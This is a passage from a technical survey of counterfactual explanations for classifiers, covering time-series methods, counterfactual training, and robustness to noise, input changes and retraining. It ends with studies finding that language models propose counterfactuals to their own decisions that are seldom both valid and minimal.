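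- **Borrowing from real series.** Native Guide finds the most similar series in another class and copies an influential segment from it into the original. The new values are realistic, but the method depends on having a suitable neighbor in the data.
- **Editing characteristic patterns.** Some methods modify *shapelets*, short patterns typical of one class. Others replace the most unusual segment. These can fail when the decision depends on a gradual trend across the whole series.
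- **Editing influential regions.** CELS learns which time steps matter most to the classifier and changes only those.
- **Editing a few segments.** Sub-SpaCE uses an evolutionary search that favors changes to a small number of continuous stretches. It needs many calls to the classifier, so it can be slow.
- **Searching through codes.** Latent-CF changes the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and reconstructs it. This helps to keep the whole series realistic, but the meaning of a change to the code may be unclear.

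Schlegel and Seidl illustrate the difference with a series from an automotive sensor. A gradient-based method might shift almost the whole series down slightly. Native Guide might replace one oscillation around step 100, and an evolutionary method might produce two alternatives, that change and one around step 250. The best explanation depends on whether one of these segments corresponds to a known event or fault.

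*TX-Gen* (Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2024) reduces the search to three whole numbers: the start of a segment, its end, and the index of a real series that guides the new values. A series with 300 steps has about 45,000 possible segments, regardless of how many values each reading can take. The guides are the series from other classes whose predicted class probabilities are most similar to the original's, so they may look quite different from the original.

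An evolutionary search then balances two aims. One is to change the class and bring the classifier's probabilities close to those for a guide. The other is to keep the change small, as measured by a combination of the share of steps changed and the l2 size of the change. The search returns several candidates, none of which is worse than another on both aims.

Restricting the search can increase the distance to the nearest counterfactual but never reduce it. If only steps 41 to 50 of the vibration readings may change, the smallest l2 change that stops the alarm is 10/√13 ≈ 2.77, compared with 0.985 when every step may change. The restricted counterfactual is easier to read, but the ripple would still stop the alarm. The restricted distance is therefore only an upper bound on r(x), and a prediction can be fragile even when the restricted counterfactual is a large, clear change.

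### The information-bottleneck method

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, published a method in August 2026 that learns where to make changes. An *information bottleneck* keeps as little of the input as possible while preserving what is needed to predict the output. Their method, TimeX++, uses two neural networks:

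1. The first network produces a mask with a 1 for every value that may change and a 0 for every value that must stay the same. Training favors masks that cover about 10% of the values and form continuous stretches.
2. The second network proposes a change E to the series. The counterfactual is x + M × E, where M is the mask, so values outside the mask stay the same.

The training loss rewards reaching the chosen class and penalizes series that look unlike the real data. Once trained, TimeX++ produces a counterfactual in a single pass. On one set of brain recordings, it processed a test set in 0.14 seconds, while the fastest competing method took 23. Training took several minutes or more, depending on the dataset and the number of classes.

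The next table shows the results for a transformer that classified heartbeat recordings of 360 time steps into two classes. Confidence is the average probability the transformer gave to the chosen class. The l2 sizes are scaled for the length of the series.

| Method | Validity | Confidence | Values changed | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 0.94 | 100% | 0.38 |
| AB-CF | 100% | 0.84 | 70% | 0.30 |
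| CONFETTI | 98% | 0.51 | 29% | 0.20 |
| TimeX++ | 85% | 0.85 | 8% | 0.77 |
| M-CELS | 23% | 0.24 | 2% | 0.06 |

TimeX++ changed far fewer values than CoMTE or AB-CF, but the l2 size of its changes was at least twice theirs. It changed the values inside the mask by about 3 units on average, while CoMTE changed every value, by about 0.3 on average. This is the same trade-off as in the vibration example. M-CELS made the smallest changes, but most did not change the class, so they were not counterfactuals.

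Across six datasets, TimeX++ changed 8% to 52% of the values, and its validity ranged from 85% to 99%. CoMTE and AB-CF had higher validity on all six, although Zheng and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than its competitors. In an easier test on four artificial datasets, where a switch to any other class counted as valid, TimeX++ reached 100% validity.

A minimum-change counterfactual should lie close to the boundary between classes, where a two-class classifier is almost evenly split. Low confidence is therefore expected, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as a weakness in CONFETTI because it means that the counterfactuals lie so close to the boundary. CONFETTI's heartbeat counterfactuals were about a quarter of the l2 size of those from TimeX++, so they give a much tighter upper bound on the minimum change. High confidence may be useful for other purposes, but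 it requires a larger change than the minimum.

Zheng and colleagues argue that keeping changes inside the mask prevents adversarial noise. However, the mask is trained partly to change the classifier's output, so it may cover a region where the classifier is unreliable. Even a change to a single pixel can be adversarial, as one-pixel attacks show. The experiments on counterfactuals measured validity, size, speed and resistance to added noise, but not whether people understood the explanations.

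### Whether a more robust model explains itself better

Restricting the search makes the explanation easier to read but leaves the model as fragile as before. Another option is to train the model so that tiny, meaningless changes no longer alter its output. The nearest counterfactual then has to change something more substantial.

Suppose the vibration monitor is retrained and gives a weight of 1 to steps 41 to 50 and 0 to all others. If the total for the same series is still 10, the l2-nearest counterfactual lowers each of those ten readings by 1. This change is easy to see, and its size is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the prediction is also about three times as robust as before.

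Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, published in January 2026, build this idea into the training of neural networks. In each round, their method does the following:

1. It picks some training examples and chooses a random target class for each one.
2. It uses the model's gradients to change each example step by step until the model assigns it to the target class. The result is a counterfactual.
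3. It also saves an earlier version from the same search, in which no feature has changed by more than a small limit. This version keeps its original label and serves as an adversarial example.
4. It updates the model with both kinds of altered input as well as the ordinary training data.

The loss has four parts:

classification loss + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × penalty on large scores

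The *divergence* is the model's target-class score for the counterfactual minus its score for a real example of that class. Minimizing it lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's, so the model gradually stops giving unrealistic inputs high scores for the class. The adversarial loss trains the model to keep its original prediction after small changes to the input. The last part keeps the scores from growing without limit.

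The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on four artificial datasets, four tabular datasets about people or housing, and images of handwritten digits. They measured *implausibility* as the average l1 distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. They measured *cost* as the counterfactual's l1 distance from the original input, with certain features, such as age, held fixed.

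| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Validity with ordinary training | Validity with counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Adult (income) | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% | 100% |
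| Average of all nine datasets | −16% | −18% | 94% | 91% |

The models also became much more robust. Under two standard attacks, the accuracy of some ordinarily trained models fell almost to zero, while models with counterfactual training lost much less accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially.

To test whether robustness improved the explanations, Altmeyer and colleagues also trained models without the divergence term. The adversarial loss alone had mixed effects on plausibility, though it improved plausibility substantially on several of the real-world tabular datasets. The divergence term accounted for most of the full method's benefit. Making a model more robust can therefore make its counterfactuals more realistic, but is not guaranteed to.

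### The cost of a more distant counterfactual

A more robust prediction takes a larger change to reverse, which makes the explanation harder to act on. Schlegel and Seidl give the example of a patient whose glucose readings would have been normal with 1,000 extra steps each day. If a more robust classifier required a change twice as large, the advice might become 2,000 extra steps.

The average fall in distance to the counterfactuals in the experiments does not contradict this. Altmeyer and colleagues measured the distance to counterfactuals found by a search that could not change certain features. Each distance is an upper bound on r(x), so it can fall because the search has become easier, even if the true minimum change has grown. The distances also measure total change across features, while the attacks limited the change to each feature separately.

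Where counterfactuals required larger changes after training, Altmeyer and colleagues mostly attribute this to the greater distance needed to reach a realistic input. On handwritten digits, the ordinary model had adversarial counterfactuals that required only small changes, and training removed them. Losing these is a disadvantage only if someone could have used them. For example, the retrained vibration monitor's minimum l2 change is about 3.2 times the original's, but nobody could have followed the original's advice to adjust 100 readings by a tenth of a unit. The retrained monitor's minimum of 3.16 is only 14% larger than the 2.77 the original required when only steps 41 to 50 could change.

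Robustness can make a sequence model harder to explain with counterfactuals. At high deletion rates, for example, the certificates of the malware detector RS-Del often rule out any counterfactual short enough for an analyst to read.

Evidence for the benefit is less direct. Altmeyer and colleagues cite work on text models in which training on counterfactuals improved robustness, but that work aimed to improve the models' performance, not their explanations. Their method needs only a model with usable gradients and a fixed set of classes, so it could in principle train a recurrent network or transformer on time series, but they did not test it on sequences. The handwritten digits may be the closest comparison, because a pixel, like a reading in a waveform, has little meaning by itself. On the digits, implausibility fell by only 6%, and the size of the change rose by 35%. A second measure of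 plausibility, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with real images, was too uncertain to show whether the counterfactuals had improved.

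## Whether a counterfactual survives noise, a changed input or retraining

A minimum-change counterfactual only just reaches the new class, so a small change to the input or the model can return it to the original one. This matters when people act on an explanation. They may carry out the change imprecisely, their circumstances may differ slightly from the recorded ones, or the model's owner may retrain the model before they finish. They can then get the old decision again, even though the explanation was correct when it was computed.

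### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

Over discrete inputs, undoing any one edit of a minimum-change counterfactual restores the original class. If x′ differs from x at exactly r(x) positions, changing one of those positions back to its original value gives an input at distance r(x) − 1 from x. Every counterfactual is at distance r(x) or more, so this input is in the same class as x. The argument also works for Levenshtein distance, because leaving out one edit from a shortest list of edits gives a word at most r(x) − 1 edits from x.

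For example, the review "a warm funny moving film" becomes negative when "bad" and "dull" replace "warm" and "funny". Restoring either original word raises the total from −1 to 1 and makes the label positive again.

Undoing any of the edits in a minimum-change counterfactual restores the original class, so one edit is always enough to change the counterfactual's class, however robust the original prediction is. The explanation therefore works only if the person makes every edit. If someone has a 95% chance of completing each of ten edits, independently of the others, the chance of getting the new decision is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

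Requiring a counterfactual to tolerate further changes increases its minimum distance from x. Suppose x′ tolerates t further changes, meaning that every input within distance t of x′ is also a counterfactual for x. Then x′ is at least r(x) + t from x. To see this, move a distance t from x′ directly towards x. The point you reach is still a counterfactual, so it is at least r(x) from x, and x′ is t farther away than that point.

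For the majority function on five bits, a counterfactual that tolerates more bit flips requires more changes to the input. Starting from 11111, the counterfactual 00011 takes three changes and tolerates no further flips, 00001 takes four and tolerates one, and 00000 takes five and tolerates two.

However, moving a counterfactual farther from the original input does not always make it more tolerant of changes. Flipping any one bit changes the output of parity, so no counterfactual for parity tolerates even one flip, no matter how far it is from the original input. In a one-dimensional embedding where the other class occupies only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, no counterfactual tolerates a change of more than 0.1.

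### How much margin random noise requires

Tolerating every change of a given size is a strict demand. For random noise, one can instead ask how often the counterfactual keeps its new class. Suppose the boundary is flat, the counterfactual lies an l2 distance m beyond it, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every reading. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can push the series back across, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Hence

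validity under noise = Φ(m / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

The vibration monitor with 100 readings has a minimum l2 change of 0.985. The table gives the distances needed when each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Margin beyond the boundary | Validity under noise | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
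| 0 | 50% | 0.985 |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 1.085 |
| 1.64 standard deviations | 95% | 1.150 |
| 2.33 standard deviations | 99% | 1.218 |

Under random noise, the nearest counterfactual fails half the time, but making the change 17% larger raises its validity to 95%. A worst-case guarantee would require a much larger change. Noise on 100 readings typically has an l2 norm of about 1, and tolerating every perturbation of that size would require a distance of at least 1.985. Random noise is less harmful than the worst case because most of it runs parallel to the decision boundary.

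### Four time-series methods under rising noise

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues tested this on real sequences in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (December 2025). They trained a network that combines an LSTM with convolutional layers on four datasets, three of heartbeats and one on epilepsy. They then used four methods to generate counterfactuals for 100 series from each dataset. NG-CF (Native Guide) borrows a segment from a real series, CoMTE replaces whole channels with those of a real series, AB-CF replaces the most influential segments, and TSEvo uses an evolutionary search.

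The researchers added Gaussian noise to the original series and to the valid counterfactuals, then checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. They raised the noise from 0 to 1.2 times the standard deviation of the series. The next table covers ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings that each have 96 time steps and belong to one of two classes.

| Method | Valid counterfactuals | Average l1 change | Confidence relative to the original | Validity as noise rises |
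|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSEvo | 90 | 17 | −0.43 | below 40% at noise level 0.4 |
| NG-CF | 72 | 19 | −0.26 | below 40% at noise level 0.4 |
| AB-CF | 60 | 30 | −0.19 | falls rapidly |
| CoMTE | 90 | 42 | +0.01 | falls gradually |

The original series were more robust to noise than the counterfactuals for all four methods. For TSEvo and NG-CF, over 65% of the originals kept their class at a noise level of 1.2, three times the level at which most of the counterfactuals had failed.

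The methods that made the smallest changes also produced the least confident and most fragile counterfactuals, as expected from the bound r(x) + t. CoMTE did best under noise, but on a series with one channel it replaces nearly every value. The resulting counterfactual is close to a real recording from the other class. It is robust but does not show which parts of the original series mattered to the classification.

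With a flat boundary, a valid counterfactual keeps its class under noise at least half the time. These counterfactuals did so less than 40% of the time, so they probably lay in narrow or sharply curved parts of the new class, where noise in most directions moves them back out.

### Carrying out the change imprecisely

*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) introduces CROCO, a method that looks for a nearby counterfactual with a limited *recourse invalidation rate*. This rate is the probability that a randomly perturbed version of the counterfactual falls back into the unwanted class. The paper gives the example of a loan applicant who is advised to earn $200 more but may end up earning $199 more.

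A gradient-based search cannot minimize this rate directly, because each disturbed version either fails or succeeds and small adjustments usually change nothing. An earlier method, PROBE, uses an approximation that can be too low. CROCO uses an upper bound. Let f be the classifier's probability for the wanted class and t the threshold it must exceed. Whenever a disturbed version fails, f is at most t, so the probability of the unwanted class is at least 1 − t. If Θ is the average probability of the unwanted class over all disturbed versions, then

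invalidation rate ≤ Θ / (1 − t)

Θ changes smoothly, unlike the rate. CROCO estimates Θ from K random samples and adds a safety margin m. The bound (estimate + m) / (1 − t) then holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−2m²K). The search minimizes the sum of penalties for a high bound, a prediction far from the wanted class and a large l1 change.

The experiments used K = 500, m = 0.1 and t = 0.5. At these settings the bound equals 0.2 plus twice the estimate, so it cannot guarantee an invalidation rate below 20%, although the targets ranged from 5% to 35%. Guaranteeing 5% would require a margin below 0.025, and so more than 5,500 samples for 99.9% confidence. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent of the counterfactual, so a search that used them to choose the counterfactual should draw new ones for the final check.

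Guyomard and colleagues generated 500 counterfactuals for each setting on three tabular datasets about income, credit and criminal justice. CROCO's measured invalidation rates were usually well below the targets, while PROBE's often exceeded them. On the credit data, CROCO's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs and more robust than PROBE's at every noise level. The same was true on the criminal-justice data except at the lowest noise level, where CROCO's were more robust but farther away. Both methods generally had lower invalidation rates than the method of Wachter and colleagues, which does not account for noise.

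No method can entirely avoid the trade-off between robustness to noise and a small change to the input. For a flat boundary, reducing the invalidation rate from 35% to 5% requires increasing the margin from 0.39 to 1.64 standard deviations of the noise. On all three datasets, CROCO's counterfactuals were farther from the original input when the noise level was higher.

### A slightly different input

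Two people with almost identical records may get very different explanations. One rejected applicant might need only a small raise, while another with similar finances has to earn much more and change other things too. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* treats this as a question of fairness between individuals. It defines *instability* as the expected distance between the counterfactual for x and the counterfactual for a perturbed copy of x.

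For a linear classifier with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the instability measured by squared l2 distance is exactly d − 1, where d is the number of features. The nearest counterfactual is a projection onto the boundary, which removes the noise perpendicular to the boundary and keeps it in the other d − 1 directions. Each of those directions adds 1 to the expected squared distance, so the instability for a series of 100 readings is 99. The paper calls this a curse of dimensionality.

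However, most of this instability does not affect the advice, because the two counterfactuals differ mainly as a result of the difference between the two inputs. The recommended change, x′ − x, always points straight at the boundary, and only its length varies. The expected squared difference between the two recommended changes is 1, whatever the number of features. For a linear classifier, similar people therefore get similar advice even when the measure is high.

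The nearest counterfactual can change abruptly when the decision boundary is not flat. Suppose an alarm sounds at temperatures of 10 degrees or below and 30 degrees or above. The nearest counterfactual is 10 degrees for an input of 19.9 and 30 degrees for an input of 20.1, so a 0.2-degree change in the input moves the counterfactual by 20 degrees.

This jump is almost the largest possible. If two inputs x and x′ in the same class are ε apart, their nearest counterfactuals are at most 2ε + 2r(x) apart, which is 20.2 for the alarm. This follows from the triangle inequality. The distance from x's counterfactual to x is r(x), the distance from x to x′ is ε, and the distance from x′ to its own nearest counterfactual is at most r(x) + ε, because x's counterfactual is also a counterfactual for x′. The bound grows with r(x), so a robust prediction leaves more room for its explanation to jump than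 a fragile one.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) uses a ball-shaped class to show that a method that returns only the nearest counterfactual cannot always give similar inputs similar counterfactuals. Two inputs on opposite sides of the center can be arbitrarily close, yet their nearest counterfactuals are a full diameter apart.

Their solution returns every counterfactual within a distance of r(x) + τ of the input, for some tolerance τ. If two inputs in the same class are less than τ/2 apart, the list for each includes the nearest counterfactual of the other. With a tolerance of 1, both alarm readings get the same two suggestions, cooling to 10 degrees or heating to 30.

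Such a list can be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it in four steps:

1. Sort the training examples from the other class by their distance from the input.
2. Keep only the closest ones.
3. Go through these in order and keep each one that lies in a sufficiently different direction from those already chosen.
4. Move each chosen example towards the input by binary search, stopping near the boundary.

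They compared this method with DiCE, which also returns several different counterfactuals, on tabular data with at most five counterfactuals per input. After a small random change to the input, the average l1 distance between the old and new sets on diabetes records was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE. On data about the popularity of news articles, the distances were 0.88 for their method and 1.73 for DiCE. The results varied widely between inputs. Their method was also much faster, taking 0.3 seconds per input on the news data, while DiCE took more than five minutes.

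Another option is to require that the counterfactual resemble real data. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, this requirement reduced the median l1 distance between the counterfactuals for original and disturbed inputs in every test. On wine data, the distance fell from 10.2 to 1.9 for a linear model. On images of handwritten digits, compressed to 40 features, it fell only from 53.7 to 48.8.

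### Guarantees against retraining

No counterfactual x′ can survive every change to the model, however far x′ is from the decision boundary. A new model could match the old one everywhere except in a tiny region around x′, where it outputs the original class. For text, this region can be a single string. If the region contains no real data, the new model is just as accurate as the old one. A guarantee can therefore cover only a limited set of model changes.

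*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) limits how far the model's parameters can change. The method replaces each parameter with an interval that covers all its allowed values, then computes a range that contains every output the changed models could give for x′. If the whole range falls on the right side of the threshold, the counterfactual is valid for all these models, even if there are infinitely many.

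One of their examples is a classifier with the score −x₁ + x₂, which outputs class 1 when the score is at least 0. The input (0.7, 0.5) is in class 0, and (0.7, 0.7) is a counterfactual with a score of exactly 0. If retraining can move each weight by up to 0.1, the counterfactual's score can fall to −1.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.14, so it may fail. Raising x₂ to 0.86 makes the lowest possible score 0.004, which keeps the counterfactual in class 1 after any such retraining. This guarantee requires changing x₂ by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

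For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues run the test by solving an optimization problem with binary variables. They use the test to repair counterfactuals from other methods. Their own method, RNCE, searches the data for examples that pass it.

Testing exactly whether a counterfactual x′ survives retraining is computationally hard in general, at least if the allowed range of change can differ between parameters. Suppose a network's first layer copies the input, and retraining can change only that layer's biases, each by up to 0.1. This has the same effect as changing each input value by up to 0.1, so the test must verify that the prediction at x′ is robust within an l∞ distance of 0.1. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every ReLU network unless P = NP.

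Sampling takes less computation and gives a probabilistic guarantee. APΔS, one of the methods compared in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tests the counterfactual on randomly perturbed copies of the network. If all 1,378 copies output the new class, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of such copies would. If the true share were lower, the chance of 1,378 successes in a row would be at most about 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or 0.1%. BetaRCE applies similar reasoning to retrained models, so its guarantee covers the kinds of retraining the user samples.

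RobX needs only the current model. It adds Gaussian noise to the counterfactual to sample nearby points, computes the model's probability for the new class at each one, and scores the counterfactual as the average of these probabilities minus their standard deviation. A high score means the model is confident throughout the neighborhood. RobX then moves low-scoring counterfactuals towards a stable training example. It assumes that a retrained model will probably agree with the current model where the current model's predictions are steady.

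Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, use agreement between models more directly. They train 40 models on random resamples of the data and record the average probability that these models give to a class at each training point. A generative model then learns where data occur at each level of agreement. The user sets a minimum level, and the method searches for a nearby counterfactual that would be realistic at that level or above. Kostrzewa and colleagues note that the method does not formally guarantee validity, which depends on how well the generative model fits the data. They tested the method on tabular data and an artificial two-dimensional dataset.

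### Testing a method on changes it was not built for

Each of these methods assumes a particular kind of model change, and its developers usually tested it on changes of their own choosing. *Robust to Which Model Change?*, published in September 2026, instead gave six robust methods and two ordinary ones the same test. The researchers trained five small neural networks on each of four tabular datasets and made 200 changed versions of every network. The changes were of eight kinds:

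- a different random initialization
- training on a random resample of the data
- deleting some training examples
- adding new examples
- flipping some labels
- different training settings
- a different number or size of layers
- small random changes to the parameters

Each method produced its counterfactuals for the original network, and the researchers checked how many stayed valid in each changed version.

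Whether a counterfactual survived depended heavily on how the model changed. On breast tumor data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived a new initialization and 16% a new architecture. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, survival fell from 96% under parameter changes to 50% under a new initialization.

The next table shows averages over all eight kinds of change. Distances are average l1 changes per feature, scaled by how much each feature typically varies.

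| Method | Survival, tumors | Distance, tumors | Survival, credit | Distance, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Wachter | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training example | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, stricter threshold | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

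Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for a new initialization and 4.9% for training on resampled data. A guarantee against small parameter changes therefore covers the least disruptive of the three kinds of change.

Widening the guarantee to cover larger parameter changes does not help. On the tumor data, APΔS allowed each parameter to change by about 0.0075, a limit estimated from brief updates with new data. Networks trained separately on resampled data differed by 0.62 to 0.71 in at least one parameter, even though their predictions were similar. When the researchers allowed changes that large, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the inputs they tried. On the credit data, APΔS allowed changes of almost 0.05, which may be why its counterfactuals survived much better there.

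RNCE also certifies counterfactuals only against small parameter changes, yet nearly all of them stayed valid after every kind of retraining tested. The paper attributes this to the retraining procedures used, not to the certificate. Other retraining procedures could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

A survival rate can also mislead because it excludes counterfactuals that were invalid before the model changed. ROAR-LIME, which approximates the network with a local linear model, had a survival rate of 93% on wine-quality data. But only 73% of its counterfactuals were valid for the original network, so only 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after the change.

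The benchmark used tables of numbers and did not include text or time series. In text, any extra margin would require at least one more edit, a difficulty that these tables don't have.

### Guaranteeing a region instead of a point

An explanation can also state which parts of the input do not matter. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues define a *conjunctive counterfactual*, which divides the positions of an input into three groups. Some change to specified values, some must keep their original values, and the rest can take any value. The model assigns the new class to every input that fits this description.

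Take their function that outputs 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 is true, at the input (1,0,0), where the output is 0. Two single changes flip it:

- Changing x2 to 1 works as long as x1 stays at 1. The value of x3 is free.
- Changing x3 to 1 works whatever x1 and x2 are.

Both counterfactuals are at distance 1, but changing x3 is the safer advice because it does not depend on anything else staying the same.

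The method first finds a contrastive explanation, which gives a counterfactual x′, and then finds a sufficient reason for the new class at x′. This sufficient reason must include every changed position, because undoing any of the changes restores the old class, whereas restoring a position outside the sufficient reason would keep the new one. The other positions in it must keep their original values, and positions outside it can vary freely.

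For the counterfactual (1,1,0), x2 must stay in the set, so the program tests only the other two features. Freeing x1 allows (0,1,0), whose output is 0, so x1 must stay fixed. Freeing x3 adds only (1,1,1), whose output is 1, so x3 is free. In general, this second stage takes at most one verifier call for each unchanged feature.

The guarantee requires no larger change than an ordinary counterfactual. For majority on five bits, changing the first three bits of 11111 to 0 guarantees an output of 0 whatever the last two are. But the guarantee fails if the person misses one of those three changes. Tolerating two flips anywhere would take five changes.

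Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, and it finished on all of them. It took 2.1 seconds on average for tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks. They also tried listing all the nearest counterfactuals for the ensembles, which is another way to avoid relying on a single point. That took more than 50 seconds on average and hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases. The completed lists had a median of 19 counterfactuals, and the longest had 17,697.

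For the tree ensembles, 58% of the features were free on average, so the explanations covered large regions. For the neural networks, only 17% were free on average, and in 22% of cases no feature was free. Choosing new values that moved the neural networks' counterfactuals farther past the boundary, without changing more features, raised the free share to 22% and cut the cases with no free feature to 12%.

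One can also compute a sufficient reason for a counterfactual from another method, but the sufficient reason may not include every changed feature. With tree ensembles, it omitted at least one for 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals and 99% of those from the Wachter method. Changing the omitted features was unnecessary as long as the features in the sufficient reason kept their values.

The definition applies equally to positions in a sequence, but changing one value in a time series can also change later ones, which is often not a problem in tables. For example, Chukwu and colleagues point out that eating fewer carbohydrates at one moment also alters later glucose readings. A conjunctive counterfactual that changes one reading is certain to work for the patient only if every later reading that shifts as a result is free. Noise causes the same problem because it disturbs all the readings at once,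 including those that must keep their exact values.

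## Language models asked for their own minimal counterfactuals

All the methods so far analyze or test a model from outside. With a large language model, a user can also ask the model what change to the input would have changed its answer. The model's reply is a *self-generated counterfactual*. For example, suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks for a counterfactual, the model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk if the man's pressure had been 110.

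Anyone can test whether a model's counterfactual is valid by submitting the altered input in a new conversation, where the first answer cannot influence the second. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) ran this test and found that models do not always give their own counterfactuals the intended label. Testing whether a smaller change would have worked is harder because it requires r(x), and a text has too many possible alterations to try them all.

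### Tasks with a known minimum

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem with tasks small enough to test every input. The model reads a short description in words and chooses between two answers:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? There are 1,920 combinations.
- **House prices:** does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1,500,000? There are 1,600 combinations.
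- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have the disease? There are 1,936 combinations.

The researchers first asked each model about every combination to build a complete table of its answers. They then asked the model to revise each combination so that its answer would change. The table shows whether the revision is valid and which counterfactual is nearest. The test compares the model's explanations only with its own answers, so the model doesn't have to be right about real houses or patients.

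They measured change with *Gower's distance*. For p features, this is

d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (range of feature k)

The distance runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite extremes. Three measures then describe the model's proposals:

- *Validity* is the share of proposals that change the model's answer.
- *Excess distance* is d(x, x′) − r(x), averaged over the valid proposals.
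- *Exact match* is the share of proposals that are nearest counterfactuals.

Suppose a model answers "above $1,500,000" whenever the area is at least 5,000 square feet. The input is a house of 4,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. Areas run from 500 to 10,000 in steps of 500, so the nearest counterfactual has 5,000 square feet, at a distance of r(x) = (1,000 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.026. A proposal of 4,500 square feet is invalid. The largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, is valid but is at a distance of 0.62, so its excess distance is 0.59.

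### Valid or small, but seldom both

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one prompt, they asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In another, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained Gower's distance. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Task | Prompt | Validity | Excess distance | Exact match |
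|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When o3 was not asked for the smallest change, its proposals were always valid but overshot the nearest counterfactual by 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 of the data's span on the three tasks. When o3 had to bring a house above the price threshold, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. That proposal gives a correct but very loose upper bound on r(x), and it reveals almost nothing about o3 because nearly any sensible model would give that house a high price.

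When the models were asked for minimal changes, the average exact match across all tasks rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task. Most proposals were now too small to change the answer. The low excess distances are less impressive than they look because they cover only valid proposals, and a very small revision is valid only if the input was already close to the boundary.

A proposed counterfactual that fails to change the prediction is more harmful than one that changes more of the input than necessary. The failed proposal gives no upper bound on r(x), and if the proposed change is too small, it makes the decision look more fragile than it is. For example, a patient who lowered their blood pressure to the suggested value would still get the same prediction.

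### What the checks rule out

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes of these failures, mostly on a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Validity on the house-price task was 100% without the demand for the smallest change and 12% to 13% with it, whether the measure was weighted l1 distance, weighted l2 distance or the distance between sentence embeddings. The choice of distance was therefore not responsible for the drop.

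The researchers used o3 to write 20 versions of each prompt, and none led to counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal, so the wording of the request did not explain the failure. Sampling the answers randomly instead of always choosing the most likely one also made little difference.

An unstable decision boundary could also have caused the failures, since a proposal might be valid under one phrasing of the task and invalid under another. To test this, the researchers asked the income question in 50 ways. Llama's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 phrasings.

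Difficulty with the arithmetic explains at most some of the failures. Given a house and four alternatives, the three reasoning models picked the closest alternative in 98% to 100% of trials, compared with 58% to 72% for the other models. Yet the reasoning models were no better than the others at finding minimal counterfactuals.

The remaining explanation is that the models cannot predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as if someone else would set the price. The researchers then prompted it to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each, and choose the closest one that would work. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. This test covered one model and one task, so it is weaker evidence than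 the main results.

### Flip rates and model size

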